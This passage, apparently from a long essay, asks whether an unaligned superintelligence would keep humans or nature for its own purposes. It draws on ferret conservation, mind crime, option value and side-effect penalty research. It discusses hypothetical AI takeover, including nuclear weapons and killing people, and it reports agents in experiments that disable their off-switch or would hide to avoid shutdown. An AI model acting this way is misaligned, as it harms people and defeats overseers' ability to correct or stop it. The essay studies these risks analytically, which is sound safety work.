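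Soares's other main objection is that the successful humans who are supposed to offer the trade may be extremely rare. If success would have taken 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, its chance was about 1 in 4 × 10²², and the survivors could barely get back a single star in exchange for everything they had. Matolcsi replies that those offering the trade don't need to share our history up to today. They could belong to any civilisation similar enough to ours to think of the same plan, including a version of humanity that took a different course 200 years ago.

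He also accepts that sparing the Earth might delay the AI as well as deprive it of a planet. Allowing for rival aliens, he puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than a hundred-millionth of what the AI could reach, and thinks enough people would contribute to offer the AI a ten-millionth. But he doesn't think any such offer would stop an AI from using nuclear weapons if it needed them to win, because taking over the real universe would be worth far more than ten planets. An AI might also ignore the whole idea.

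The test would matter most while the AI was young, when it couldn't easily see through a simulation and people were most dangerous to it. The reward also depends on how the AI preserves us. Matolcsi would give it ten planets for leaving humanity alone, or fewer if it killed people in the takeover. He would give it two if it killed everyone but ran their brain emulations in a virtual world, as long as his advisers were satisfied that the emulations were conscious. He offers nothing for records that the AI never runs. If the emulations take almost no resources and the living Earth takes one planet, the AI should choose the Earth when 8 × *p* is greater than *b*, which means *p* must be above 1/9, or about 11%. A reserve earns more than a zoo here only because the person offering the reward cares how people live.

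## What would life be like for those it kept?

Matolcsi cares how the people an AI kept would live, but an AI that kept them only to learn from them would not. We therefore have to infer their living conditions from what it would want to learn.

### What a researcher needs

An AI that wants to know how people generally behave can study a sample. A random sample of *n* people is enough to estimate the share who would do something, with a margin of error of at most about 0.98/√*n*. That is 3 percentage points for a thousand people and 0.3 for a hundred thousand. To eliminate the remaining 0.3, the AI would have to keep everyone, 80,000 times as many people. It would need larger groups to study rare diseases or how cities work, but the counter-letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, is probably right that it would need far fewer people than are alive now.

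A sample of free people would also be hard to experiment on. To find out why people do something, the AI would have to change one thing and hold everything else steady, which is almost impossible while they choose where they live and whom they talk to. It would learn more from many similar groups whose food, neighbours and news it controlled, and it would want fresh subjects for each new trial. If it wanted to know how people behave without interference, it would have a reason to leave some of them alone, as the essay on complexity argued, but it would then also leave them untreated during an epidemic.

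The AI would make its subjects comfortable only as far as this improved the research. It would probably provide some comfort, because frightened or sick people are a poor guide to how healthy people behave, but it would take away their food if it were studying famine. Suppose that food, shelter and medicine for one group use 10 units of resources and make possible research worth 80. Company and varied surroundings use another 5 units and improve the research by 8, so the AI provides those as well. Letting people leave would use another 20 and improve the research by 2, so the AI keeps them confined.

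### How people keep ferrets

Conservationists already keep small populations of rare animals for a purpose, including the black-footed ferret, a North American predator. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Species Status Assessment Report for the Black-footed Ferret (Mustela nigripes)* (2019), biologists thought in 1979 that the ferret was extinct, but a last colony turned up in Wyoming in 1981. When disease struck the colony, biologists took every survivor into captivity. Apart from a few recent additions by cloning, today's captive population descends from 15 of those animals. Many of the 15 were related, and together they had only as much genetic variety as seven unrelated ferrets.

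The programme aims to keep about 240 breeding animals, give or take 35, and in 2018 six facilities held 301. The ferrets don't choose their mates. Staff work out each animal's mean kinship, which is its average relatedness to the whole population:

MKᵢ = (1/N) × Σⱼ fᵢⱼ,

where *N* is the number of animals and *fᵢⱼ* is the chance that a gene picked at random from animal *i* and the matching gene from animal *j* are copies of the same ancestral gene. They then favour animals with a low score, because these carry genes that few others have. When a male from a rare line doesn't breed, they may use artificial insemination.

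The captive ferrets retain 85.66% of their founders' genetic diversity. This share is 1 minus the average mean kinship, so their average kinship is 14.34%, slightly above the 12.5% of half-siblings. The share falls by about 0.17 percentage points a year, and the programme aims to have 80% left after 25 years. At that rate, about 81% would be left. Some of the ferrets have kinked tails or a missing kidney, and the share of females that give birth has been falling, perhaps partly because of inbreeding.

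By 2018 the programme had produced about 9,300 kits, or roughly 300 a year. It now keeps 80 to 100 each year for breeding, releases most of the others, and uses some for education or research. In one trial, researchers vaccinated 16 ferrets against plague and infected them six months later. Eleven survived, while all eight unvaccinated ferrets in the control group died. Most captive ferrets now get the vaccine, so the trial helped the species but not those eight. Many zoos try to avoid having spare animals, and Lincoln Park Zoo's *Population Management Guidelines* (2020) lists preventing "unnecessary surplus animals" among the reasons for planning a population.

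How many people would an AI need for a programme like this? Breeders often aim to keep 90% of a species' genetic diversity for 100 years. In a population that mates at random, the share left after *t* generations is

(1 − 1/(2Nₑ))ᵗ,

where *Nₑ* is the effective population size, roughly the number of animals that breed on equal terms. With generations of 25 years, an effective population of 20 people would meet the usual target. To keep 90% for 10,000 years, the AI would need about 1,900. The real number would have to be several times larger, because some people have no children and others have many, but it might still be under 10,000, or about one in a million of the people alive today.

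If it stored frozen cells, the AI could manage with even fewer. In 2020, scientists cloned a ferret from the frozen cells of Willa, a female who had died without living descendants. Her samples contain three times as much genetic diversity as the living population, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2024). Antonia, a later clone of Willa, has had kits. Revive & Restore, which helped to clone the ferrets, counts 15 animals in the breeding population that carry Willa's genes (*Five Years Later*), which makes her an eighth founder.

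The people who run the ferret programme restrict the animals' lives a great deal, even though they want the species to flourish. Because they aim to return ferrets to the prairie, they have somewhere to send the surplus. An AI that kept people for information would have nowhere comparable to release them, so it would have to prevent births or dispose of the people it didn't need.

### Tegmark's zookeeper

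In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Tegmark (2017) describes an all-powerful AI that keeps some humans "who feel treated like zoo animals and occasionally lament their fate". *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises this "zookeeper" future and 11 others from the book. Tegmark supposes that the zoo uses hardly any of the AI's resources, and that the AI keeps a minimal breeding population as "an entertaining curiosity", much as we keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums.

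He points out that people design zoos for their own happiness rather than the pandas', so humans in the AI's zoo should expect less fulfilling lives than they could have. He compares the zookeeper with two kinder AIs using the psychologist Abraham Maslow's ranking of human needs, which rises from food and safety to things like meaning. One of the kinder AIs gives people education and fun, and the other gives them a sense of purpose. The zookeeper provides food, safety and "enough habitat enrichment to make the humans interesting to observe".

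Even life in Tegmark's zoo may be better than what a paperclip maximizer would offer. Tegmark's zookeeper AI enjoys watching people, so it has a lasting reason to give them things to do. A paperclip maximizer would do this only while its research required it. Zoos run by people also improved partly because visitors disliked seeing animals pace in bare cages. The paperclip maximizer would have no visitors, except perhaps alien judges it could deceive.

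Tegmark describes a second way this could happen. People might build an AI to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy, but not tell it that those humans should also be free. The AI might then shut them in a "happiness factory" with virtual reality and drugs, and use the rest of the Earth for something else. These people would probably suffer less than research subjects, because the AI's goal would at least include their happiness.

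### Breeding people to suit the keeper

Over thousands of generations, the AI could also change what people are like. Dogs descend from wolves that began to live with humans at least 15,000 years ago, and the change can be much faster when somebody intends it. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began to breed foxes for tameness alone. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups were eager for human contact. Ten human generations would take about 250 years, which is no time at all to an AI with plans for other galaxies. (Belyaev's foxes came from fur farms, whose owners may already have favoured calm animals, so he may have had a head start.)

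Captivity would change the populations an AI kept over generations, even if the AI didn't intend it. In any captive population, the individuals that cope best with captivity tend to have the most offspring. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service encourages using wild-born ferrets to start new colonies, partly because they have been through natural selection that captive ferrets don't face.

*Living with AGI*, a forum post, argues that an AI that wanted obedient people would condition them rather than edit their genes or brains, because the results of editing are hard to predict. People who were comfortable, well fed and entertained would fear losing what the AI gave them, and the post predicts that such conditioning would make people obedient within a few generations. But a superintelligence might find genetics much easier to predict than the post assumes, and it could use both methods.

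An AI that wanted information would have a good reason not to tame its subjects, since you can't learn much about how wolves hunt by watching spaniels. But it could store the original genomes and tame only the living people, especially if it still worried that they might resist. It could then make untamed humans whenever it needed them for an experiment.

The traits an AI chose to breed into people could harm them, even if they were also bred to like captivity and might honestly say that they didn't want to leave. Many dogs seem happy, but bulldog breeders wanted large heads, and most bulldog litters are now born by caesarean section. An AI that wanted quiet, compact people who ate little could do something similar to us without wishing us any harm.

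### Would a stored person have survived?

If the AI kept only preserved brains or scans and never ran them, the people in the archive would experience nothing. Some of them might still be better off than if the AI had kept nothing, depending on what makes someone the same person over time.

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that a person is the pattern and the process in a head and body, rather than the material that supports them. On this view, if the AI made an accurate enough scan of you and ran it as an emulation, you would wake up. Others think a person is a particular living body, or at least a particular brain. If they are right, an AI that destroyed your brain to scan it would kill you, and the emulation would be somebody new who remembered being you.

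A third view holds that a person survives only if their stream of consciousness is unbroken. This is hard to reconcile with some heart operations, in which surgeons cool patients until the electrical activity of the brain stops. The patients lose consciousness completely, yet nobody thinks a different person wakes up. Someone who holds this view can reply that the same brain was there throughout, but then survival seems to depend mostly on the brain.

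| What makes someone the same person | A scan the AI never runs | A scan the AI runs later |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern of the mind | A pause that never ends | The person wakes up |
| The same living body or brain | Death | Death, and then a new person with the same memories |
| Unbroken consciousness | Death | Death, and then a new person with the same memories |

The pattern view also has a well-known difficulty. If the AI ran your scan twice, it would make two people who could meet and disagree, so they couldn't both be you. Parfit, the philosopher behind the hitchhiker puzzle, concluded that being the same person isn't what matters. He thought that if someone in the future has your memories and character for the right sort of reason, that is about as good as ordinary survival. But in David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers, about 54% accepted or leaned towards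 the view that replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation would be death, and about 27% thought the person would survive.

The dispute matters less than it seems to if the AI never runs the archive. Moravec's definition of a person includes the process as well as the pattern, and the process has stopped in a file that isn't running. Even if he is right, the person stored there experiences no more than if the AI had deleted the file.

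The views give different answers when there is some chance that the AI will run the file. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it will run your scan for 50 years. On the pattern view, you gain an average of half a year of life, but if you are your body, you gain none, though someone very like you may have a life. If the AI instead kept your brain frozen and could thaw and revive it, even someone who believes in bodily continuity might accept that you had survived. But if the AI had fixed the brain in chemicals or set it in resin, it could recover only the pattern.

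Of course, you might not want the half-year, because the AI would have run your scan for its own purposes.

### Minds run for study

In the forum debate on predicting aliens, one participant agreed that an AI would have a motive to study humans, but pointed out that this wouldn't protect their lifespan or quality of life, whether they were simulated, kept as brains in vats, or living in a staged world without knowing it. He thought this motive suggested short lives and poor conditions, like those of the past.

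An AI that wanted to know how human history might have gone would have to simulate people as they really lived. For most of history, about half of all children died before they grew up. If the AI spared them, it would get the history wrong, because families and economies would have developed differently. And if it wanted to know how often such a history leads to a machine like itself, it would have to run the simulation many times.

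In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used "mind crime" to mean harm that an AI does to minds inside its own computations. An AI that tries to predict people may build models of them so detailed that the models are conscious. It could then create an enormous number of these simulated people, put each through some situation to see what happens, and erase them when it has its answer. It might do this just to plan a negotiation, without being cruel or having any interest in preserving anyone.

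The numbers could be very large even if the AI hardly bothered with such research. Sotala and Gloor, in a paper on superintelligence and suffering, cite an estimate by Bostrom that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. An AI that gave a trillionth of one star's output to the study of humans could therefore run

10²⁵ × 10⁻¹² = 10¹³

of them at once, or more than a thousand times the present population of the Earth.

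This matters morally only if simulated people can feel, which is an open question. Many philosophers think anything that works the same way as a brain would have the same experiences. Some neuroscientists disagree. According to integrated information theory, for example, consciousness depends on the machine's physical structure, and an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness, whatever program it ran.

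The AI would also save resources by using the simplest model that predicted what it needed to know, and a simple model of a person may not be a person. Economists can predict a good deal about how people shop without simulating anyone's brain. An AI that worked this way would cause suffering only where simple models failed and it turned to more detailed ones. But it would have no reason to choose a slightly less accurate model that felt nothing over a more accurate one that had feelings, or to find out which models had them.

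### Is a zoo better than extinction?

One reader of the 2023 open letter worried that if it persuaded an AI to keep humanity, it might replace extinction with suffering on a huge scale, since its arguments gave the AI no reason to make human lives worth living. The reader wasn't confident that the letter would change the chances of either outcome. Many people think that some fates are worse than death, and Sotala and Gloor say that a civilisation might likewise survive in a way that was worse than extinction, with most people suffering enormously for most of their lives.

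It may not take a large chance of such a fate to make preservation a bad bet. Count extinction as 0, a tolerable zoo as 1 and a terrible one as −20. If *p* is the chance that the zoo is terrible, it is worth asking for only if

(1 − p) − 20p > 0,

so *p* has to be below 1/21, or about 5%. Somebody who thinks the worst zoos are only as bad as the tolerable ones are good would accept a *p* of up to 50%. The letter's small chance of working makes no difference to this, because it makes the possible harm smaller along with the possible benefit.

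If Nesov is right that useful creatures tend to be treated worse, *p* is higher for an AI that keeps people for research than for one that keeps them out of slight kindness. Arguing that people would be useful research subjects could then be the most dangerous way to ask an AI to spare them.

Even so, many people would choose the zoo over extinction. Tegmark presents his zookeeper scenario as an improvement for anyone who wants at least some humans to remain "no matter what", and says that most people he knows cringe at the thought of extinction. His friends disagreed about which of his futures was best. One reader of the open letter thought a heartfelt appeal would work better than its arguments, and told the AI that they didn't want to die.

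A confined life may also be worth living more often than people assume. Patients with locked-in syndrome are awake but almost completely paralysed, and many can communicate only by moving their eyes. In a 2011 study, Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues asked 65 of them whether they were happy, and 47 said they were. Many of the patients contacted didn't take part, and they may have been worse off. The patients also had carers who wished them well, which the AI's captives wouldn't have. Still, the result suggests that a dull, safe zoo might be much better than it sounds.

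People in a zoo would also have some chance of getting out. The ferrets went from a handful of captives to about 340 animals in the wild at 14 sites, though plague wiped out the colonies at 15 other sites and the wild population still depends on constant help. If people in a zoo had the same one in a million chance of regaining their freedom every year, they would almost certainly be free within ten million years. But a superintelligence would presumably look for weaknesses in its zoo and fix them, which would lower the chance over time. If the chance began at one in a thousand and halved every year, the total chance of ever getting free would never exceed 0.2%.

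The ferrets returned to the prairie because their keepers wanted them there. People kept by an AI could leave only if it changed its goals or lost control, or if someone else freed them. If humans went extinct, they could return only if somebody found an archive and wanted to use it.

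## Why would a universe that keeps its options open not be a good one?

The fate of the rest of the universe, like that of the people in the zoo, would depend on what the AI wanted. An AI that wants only paperclips may store genomes, study a few captives and put off acts it can't undo, and this sounds much better than a universe full of paperclips. But it does these things in order to make more paperclips. The argument has six steps:

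1. An agent that values something only as a means keeps it only while it is the best use of the resources it takes up.
2. The agent keeps as little of it as will do the job.
3. Everything else goes towards the agent's final goal.
4. How good the universe becomes therefore depends almost entirely on whether that goal is a good one.
5. If nobody managed to give the AI a good goal, it probably doesn't have one.
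6. So the universe it makes will probably not be good, however carefully the AI keeps its options open along the way.

Fox and Shulman came to a similar conclusion after considering three ways greater intelligence might make a machine kinder. It might treat people well because this served its other goals, because it had a lasting disposition to be benevolent, or because it valued human welfare for its own sake. They thought none of these was likely to be enough unless somebody deliberately designed the machine to be kind.

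*Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) summarizes a talk in which Fox said that people treat others well for instrumental reasons when the others can monitor, punish and reward them. We may be unable to do any of this to a superintelligence, just as horses can't do it to us. Cannon objected that the animal rights movement is growing anyway. But that movement consists of people who care about animals, so its growth is better evidence that caring can spread than that usefulness protects anyone.

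Cannon also asked whether an AI could win at chess or make money if it destroyed the surroundings that make chess and money possible. It probably couldn't, but it would need to keep very little of them. It could play chess against a weak program, and two computers could trade with each other.

### How option value runs out

In the forest example, the AI's record was worth 9.5 units, or 95% of a 1% chance at 1,000 units. Suppose that storing it uses 0.1 units in each period, and that the AI now searches it with a method that would find the useful thing 90% of the time if it were there. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the thing is there falls to

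(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99) ≈ 0.1%.

A second failed search cuts the chance to about 0.01%. The record is then worth 0.95 × 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.095 units, less than the 0.1 needed to store it for another period, so the AI deletes it.

A successful search could end the same way, because once the AI has found the process, it needs only the recipe. Before searching, the AI can't expect the search to make it more pessimistic on average, since the small chance of success balances the large chance of disappointment. But either result leaves it with less to learn, and the record is valuable only for what the AI might still learn.

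New problems would give the AI new reasons to search, and storage might use far less than 0.1 units. By the earlier estimates, the genomes of every known and unknown species of animal, plant and fungus would weigh a few milligrams, so the AI might never bother to delete them. An archive could therefore last a very long time, but one reader of *The value of preserving reality* doubted that this would help us much. The reader thought an unfriendly AI was unlikely ever to remake humanity from its databank, so storing people would in practice be much like killing them. A zoo or a reserve uses far more resources than an archive, so the AI would have a reason to get rid of it much sooner.

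The same thing happens to almost any agent that learns. *exploration vs exploitation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a simple learner that acts at random with probability *p* and otherwise takes the best action it knows. *p* starts at 1, when the learner knows nothing, and falls as it learns.

In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out how little exploring a good learner needs to do in the long run. Suppose it must choose between two options *T* times, and one is better on average. It needs to try the worse option only about

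ln(T) / D

times, where *D* measures how easily a single result tells the options apart. If *D* is 0.01, that means about 1,400 times in a million choices, but only about 2,100 times in a billion. The share of its choices that the learner devotes to exploring falls from 0.14% to 0.0002%. This assumes that the options don't change. If they do, the learner has to keep checking, but only those that might have become better than the one it uses.

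In 2009, Yudkowsky described what this would mean for a paperclip maximizer. Early on, it would put a lot of resources into finding better ways to harvest stars and make paperclips. As improvements became harder to find, it would spend less time thinking and more time making paperclips, repeating the best method it knew without getting bored.

People get bored, perhaps because boredom helped our ancestors explore. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* proposes that boredom is a signal that helps us choose between exploring and using what we already know, and that we may have come to value information for its own sake. We keep wanting new things even when we have nothing more to gain from them. An AI can explore efficiently without this desire, so we can't assume it would share our need for variety.

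One reader thought Yudkowsky was describing his own tastes, since many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year. Yudkowsky replied that such lives look repetitive only from a distance. For example, these people don't watch the same film every time they go to the cinema.

### What a goal leaves out

Yudkowsky argued more generally that human values have several parts and that losing even one of them could ruin the future. An AI with nearly all our values but no boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. If it valued the feeling of discovery but not discovery itself, it might feel forever that it had made discoveries without making any. If it valued discoveries but not experience, it might make real ones with nobody there to enjoy them.

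How bad this is depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose ten things make a future good, and we score each from 0 to 1. If we multiply the scores, a future with nine perfect scores and one zero is worth nothing, and a future that scores 0.9 on everything is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If we average them, both futures are worth 0.9.

Multiplying seems right for consciousness, because it is hard to see how discoveries could be good for anyone if nobody experienced anything. It is less clearly right for boredom, since someone who thinks pleasure is the only good might accept a universe that repeated the best possible moment forever. This dispute matters mainly for an AI whose values are nearly right. The paperclip AI's goal includes none of the ten things, so the future it wants is worth nothing on either method.

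In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modeled this problem formally. In their model, people care about several things that compete for the same resources, but the AI's goal includes only some of them. The AI keeps moving resources away from the things its goal leaves out, because each transfer slightly increases something the goal includes. Under fairly general conditions, people eventually end up worse off than if they had never switched the AI on.

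Keeping options open doesn't fix an incomplete goal, because the paperclip AI values an option only for the paperclips it might lead to.

### Agents that keep states within reach

Some simple agents preserve options because the researchers who built them made this part of the goal. The researchers wanted to prevent side effects. For example, a robot carrying a box across a room might break a vase because nobody told it that vases matter.

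In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues gave an agent its usual reward minus a penalty for moving the world away from some baseline. A fixed rule against irreversible acts would stop the agent from making an omelette, since it would have to break eggs. With a penalty, the agent will still break the eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough, but it won't break a vase to make its walk slightly shorter.

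To measure how far the world has moved, they start with how easily the agent can get from one state to another. The reachability R(x; y) of state *y* from state *x* is 1 if the agent is already there and gets smaller the more steps it needs. If *s′* is the baseline and *sₜ* is the present state, the penalty is

d(sₜ; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σₛ max(R(s′; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0),

which is the average loss of reachability over all |S| possible states.

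The average matters because an earlier measure measured only whether the agent could return to the baseline. Both measures were tested in a small simulated room where a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box sideways, where the box can still be moved, or take a shorter route and push it into a corner, where it gets stuck. The agent can't restore the exact starting state in either case, because even if it pushes the box back from the side, it ends up on the wrong side of the box. The earlier measure therefore gives both actions the maximum penalty of 1. Suppose there are ten equally important states, and pushing the box sideways puts one permanently out of reach while pushing it into the corner puts six out of reach. The new penalties are 0.1 and 0.6, so the agent has a reason to take the longer route.

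Even with a good measure, an agent can behave badly if it compares the world with the wrong baseline. In another of the team's tasks, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, who will eat it if it reaches the end. The agent only has to walk to a certain square, and can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. But eating the sushi is irreversible, so if the agent loses reward whenever the world departs from its starting state, it knocks the sushi off the belt to stop the person from eating it.

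A superintelligence with this incentive could do enormous harm. Children grow up, people invent things, and societies change in ways nobody can undo. An AI that tried to keep the world as it was when it was switched on might leave forests standing and keep everyone alive, but it would have a reason to prevent all of these changes.

The team next tried comparing the world with how it would have been if the agent had never done anything. The agent now left the sushi alone, but it took a vase off a conveyor belt to earn its reward, then put it back so that it would break, as it would have without the agent. The team then compared each action with doing nothing at that moment, and looked ahead for delayed effects. Combined with relative reachability, this avoided all the bad behaviour the team tested for, though they didn't claim to have solved the whole problem.

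Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measured the agent's ability to achieve other goals instead of its ability to reach states. They gave it a set of extra reward functions, usually 30, which they generated at random. If Qᵢ(s, a) is how much of reward *i* the agent could collect after taking action *a* in state *s*, its adjusted reward is

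R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, nothing),

where λ sets how cautious it is. Finishing the task ends the game, so every Qᵢ falls to zero and the fraction equals 1. An agent that earns 1 for finishing therefore keeps only 1 − λ, and if λ is above 1 it never finishes.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. If an agent that is about to be switched off hides instead, it becomes much better able to achieve all its goals than if it did nothing. A penalty for losses alone would let it hide, which would protect the agent's options at the expense of people's.

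The five test tasks checked whether the agent would wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, rescue a vase and put it back, or stop a pallet on its way to someone. As few as five random goals could discourage side effects without anyone telling the agent what a side effect was. But the simplest version disabled its off-switch because it looked only one step ahead. With the usual settings, an act that saved the agent from shutdown could count as a change of 1 when it should have counted as 250. Other versions looked nine steps ahead.

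In 2020 Turner and other colleagues tested the method in SafeLife, a much more complicated game, where one random goal often sufficed. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts as the system runs, which gives formal guarantees about how often the system breaks its limits. Agents that use software tools still have trouble with much simpler effects. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites Li's finding that leading agents repeated a change in 56–74% of trials where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had gone through twice.

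Even a superintelligence with a perfect version of these penalties might clear the forest. Suppose reachability falls by 1% for every year the agent would need to get somewhere. If the AI could regrow the forest from an archive in 100 years, the forest's reachability would fall from 1 to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If it could do so in five years, reachability would fall only to about 0.95. A more capable AI could regrow the forest faster, so it would face a smaller penalty for destroying it. It might also kill people and rebuild them later with hardly any penalty, because the penalty depends on whether it can get back to a state with people in it, not on what happens to the people in the meantime.

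### Could the means be good in themselves?

An AI might have to build so many interesting things to reach its goal that we would be glad of them, whatever the goal was. Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on LessWrong, defended a similar idea under the name "universal instrumental values". He argued that agents with serious long-term plans would all begin with convergent goals such as acquiring resources, partly to avoid fates such as being eaten by aliens. They would therefore behave alike for a very long time, whatever they finally wanted. Another LessWrong writer had gone further and horrified most readers by suggesting that we should treat these shared instrumental goals as valuable in themselves.

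In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, someone asked how a paperclip maximizer could be dull if it mastered nuclear fusion, nanotechnology, space travel and dismantling planets. Someone also compared human values to the 8,000 parts of the formula that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue used to judge positions. Those parts helped it win, and anyone who knew that winning was the goal could replace them. Our values might likewise be rough methods for surviving that evolution produced, and a better survivor could do without them.

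Another reader replied that if Deep Blue had loved those 8,000 parts for their own sake, losing them would have been a disaster for it, even if it kept winning. This seems right. Knowing that evolution gave us friendship because it helped our ancestors survive doesn't make us willing to swap our friends for something that helps more. As for the science, the AI would do less of it as it ran out of useful discoveries, and there might be no one to enjoy it.

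A 2026 post on LessWrong makes a stronger case. It argues that an AI that only wanted paperclips would still fill the universe with varied intelligent life. Paperclips can't defend themselves, and an AI that spreads through space can't know what threats it will meet, so it would need flexible intelligence to respond to them. It would also need a great many separate minds, because orders travel no faster than light and it couldn't control everything from one place. The post predicts that these minds would become distinct individuals as they saw different things and faced different local conditions.

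The speed of light is a good reason for the AI to want many minds. A mind near the Sun could hear about a threat 13 billion kilometres away, nearly three times the distance to Neptune, and get an order back there within a day. For a threat at the nearest other star, the same exchange would take more than eight years. The AI would probably want at least one mind for each star, and with 10²¹ stars that would be over a hundred billion minds for every person alive today.

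The guards' lives might not be good. One reader of the post thought they might have fun planning how to defend their paperclips, but might also be constantly anxious or feel almost nothing. Another suggested that they could live in permanent torment if this made the paperclips safer. The AI would give its guards whatever feelings made them guard best, just as it would feed its captives only as well as its research required. It could also stop the guards from caring about anything except paperclips. The post's author says that sharing a goal doesn't make them less individual, because any two people share over 99.5% of their DNA. But unlike the guards, people with almost the same DNA disagree about what to do with their lives.

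This is still the best objection to the idea that almost everything will end up as paperclips. If the guards happened to enjoy their work, the universe might contain an enormous amount of happiness. But the argument doesn't make happiness more likely than misery, and the author thinks we would still need to add some special respect for human-like life.

### Would a superintelligence have a goal like that?

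Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, disagreed about whether a superintelligence would ever want something as pointless as paperclips. Ben Goertzel, who runs an AI company, accepted that any level of intelligence might in principle go with any goal, but didn't think this mattered. He proposed an "interdependency thesis", that intelligence and goals are closely related in practice. He thought a superintelligence built to calculate digits of pi and connected to the real world would very likely end up with a less idiotic goal.

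Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an AI risk research group, asked why a superintelligence would change its goal. A system whose goal is to compute digits of pi can predict that it will compute fewer of them if its goal changes, so it has a reason to keep that goal. A reader added that pi is a bad example because many intelligent people already devote their lives to it.

Goertzel had two better points. The first is that Bostrom had said certain subgoals help with a "wide range" of final goals, which doesn't mean nearly all of them, so it doesn't follow that the AIs we build will pursue those subgoals. The second is that we may be wrong to think of a superintelligence as optimising anything. Goertzel compared us to a dog that thinks of a human as a power for eating and mating, which is partly accurate but misses most of what humans do. Thorstad's *What power seeking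 theorems do not show* also challenges the appeal to convergent goals in arguments about power. If they are right, an AI may have less reason to take the forest than most people in this debate assume. But gathering information is also a convergent goal, so the AI may have less reason to study the forest as well.

Goertzel had a strong intuition that his AI system would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he admitted that he could only argue this was plausible. His thesis also needs a further premise, because even if greater intelligence rules out stupid goals, a superintelligence might devote the universe to a branch of mathematics far too deep for us to follow, which would do no more for us or the forest than devoting it to paperclips.

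If there are objective moral facts, a superintelligence might discover them and act on them. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung considers the view that judging something to be right necessarily motivates an agent to do it. He denies that this rules out a superintelligence with bad goals, and predicts that one whose goals were bad for humanity would usually keep them, however good its moral judgement.

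In 2018, Christiano asked a related question about which AIs we should be happy to leave the universe to if they didn't share our goals. He separated two easily confused properties. An AI may be able to suffer, in which case we shouldn't mistreat it, and it may want things that would be good if it got them. An AI could have either property without the other, and sympathy for an AI isn't a reason to approve of whatever it does with the universe. But Christiano thought some AIs might have both, such as a civilisation that had evolved in a simulation and would have treated us well if our positions were reversed.

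A future without human control could be worthwhile, because the AI's values could be very different from ours and still include friendship, discovery, or the welfare of other beings. But that future would be good because of what the AI wanted for its own sake, not because it had kept its options open.

### What a living forest would still be worth

Some people think living things have value whether or not anyone benefits from them. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth spending his final hours destroying every animal and plant he could. Nobody would ever miss them, but many people feel he would be doing something wrong. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay on values felt similarly about a world without people, and found the idea of ruins standing silently among trees very beautiful.

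On this view, a reserve would save part of what matters even if the AI kept it only for data, because the forest's value doesn't depend on its keeper's motives. That part might be large, since Earth is the only planet with life as far as anyone knows, and an AI that left it alone would leave all non-human life in place. An archive would save much less if Davinack and Daniels are right that a species is an unbroken line of descent.

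This is probably the strongest reason to prefer a useful forest to no forest. But the AI would still clear the forest once it had nothing more to learn there. People who care mainly about welfare may also wonder how good the forest is for its animals, since many starve or die very young.

### A small share of a very large universe

The AI might not have to keep much for the result to be good by our standards. By the earlier estimate, a trillionth of one star's output could support 10¹³ minds, about 85 times the roughly 117 billion people who have ever been born. Even if nearly everything else became paperclips, this share could support more good lives than the Earth ever has.

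How comforting this is depends partly on how we value very large numbers of lives. Suppose people had a billionth of 10²¹ stars, or 10¹² stars. If twice as many good lives are twice as good, they would have a billionth of the possible value. If each tenfold increase in the number of stars adds the same amount of value, and we count a single star as zero, they would have 12/21, or about 57%, of the possible value.

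But both calculations assume that people could decide how to use their share. If the AI decided, it would use the same trillionth of a star to run whatever minds were most useful to it, however badly they fared. A share this small could be wonderful for us if the AI let us use it as we liked, which is roughly what Nesov hopes a slightly kind AI would do. An AI that kept us only because we were useful would have no reason to give us that freedom, because we would be unlikely to use our share for paperclips.
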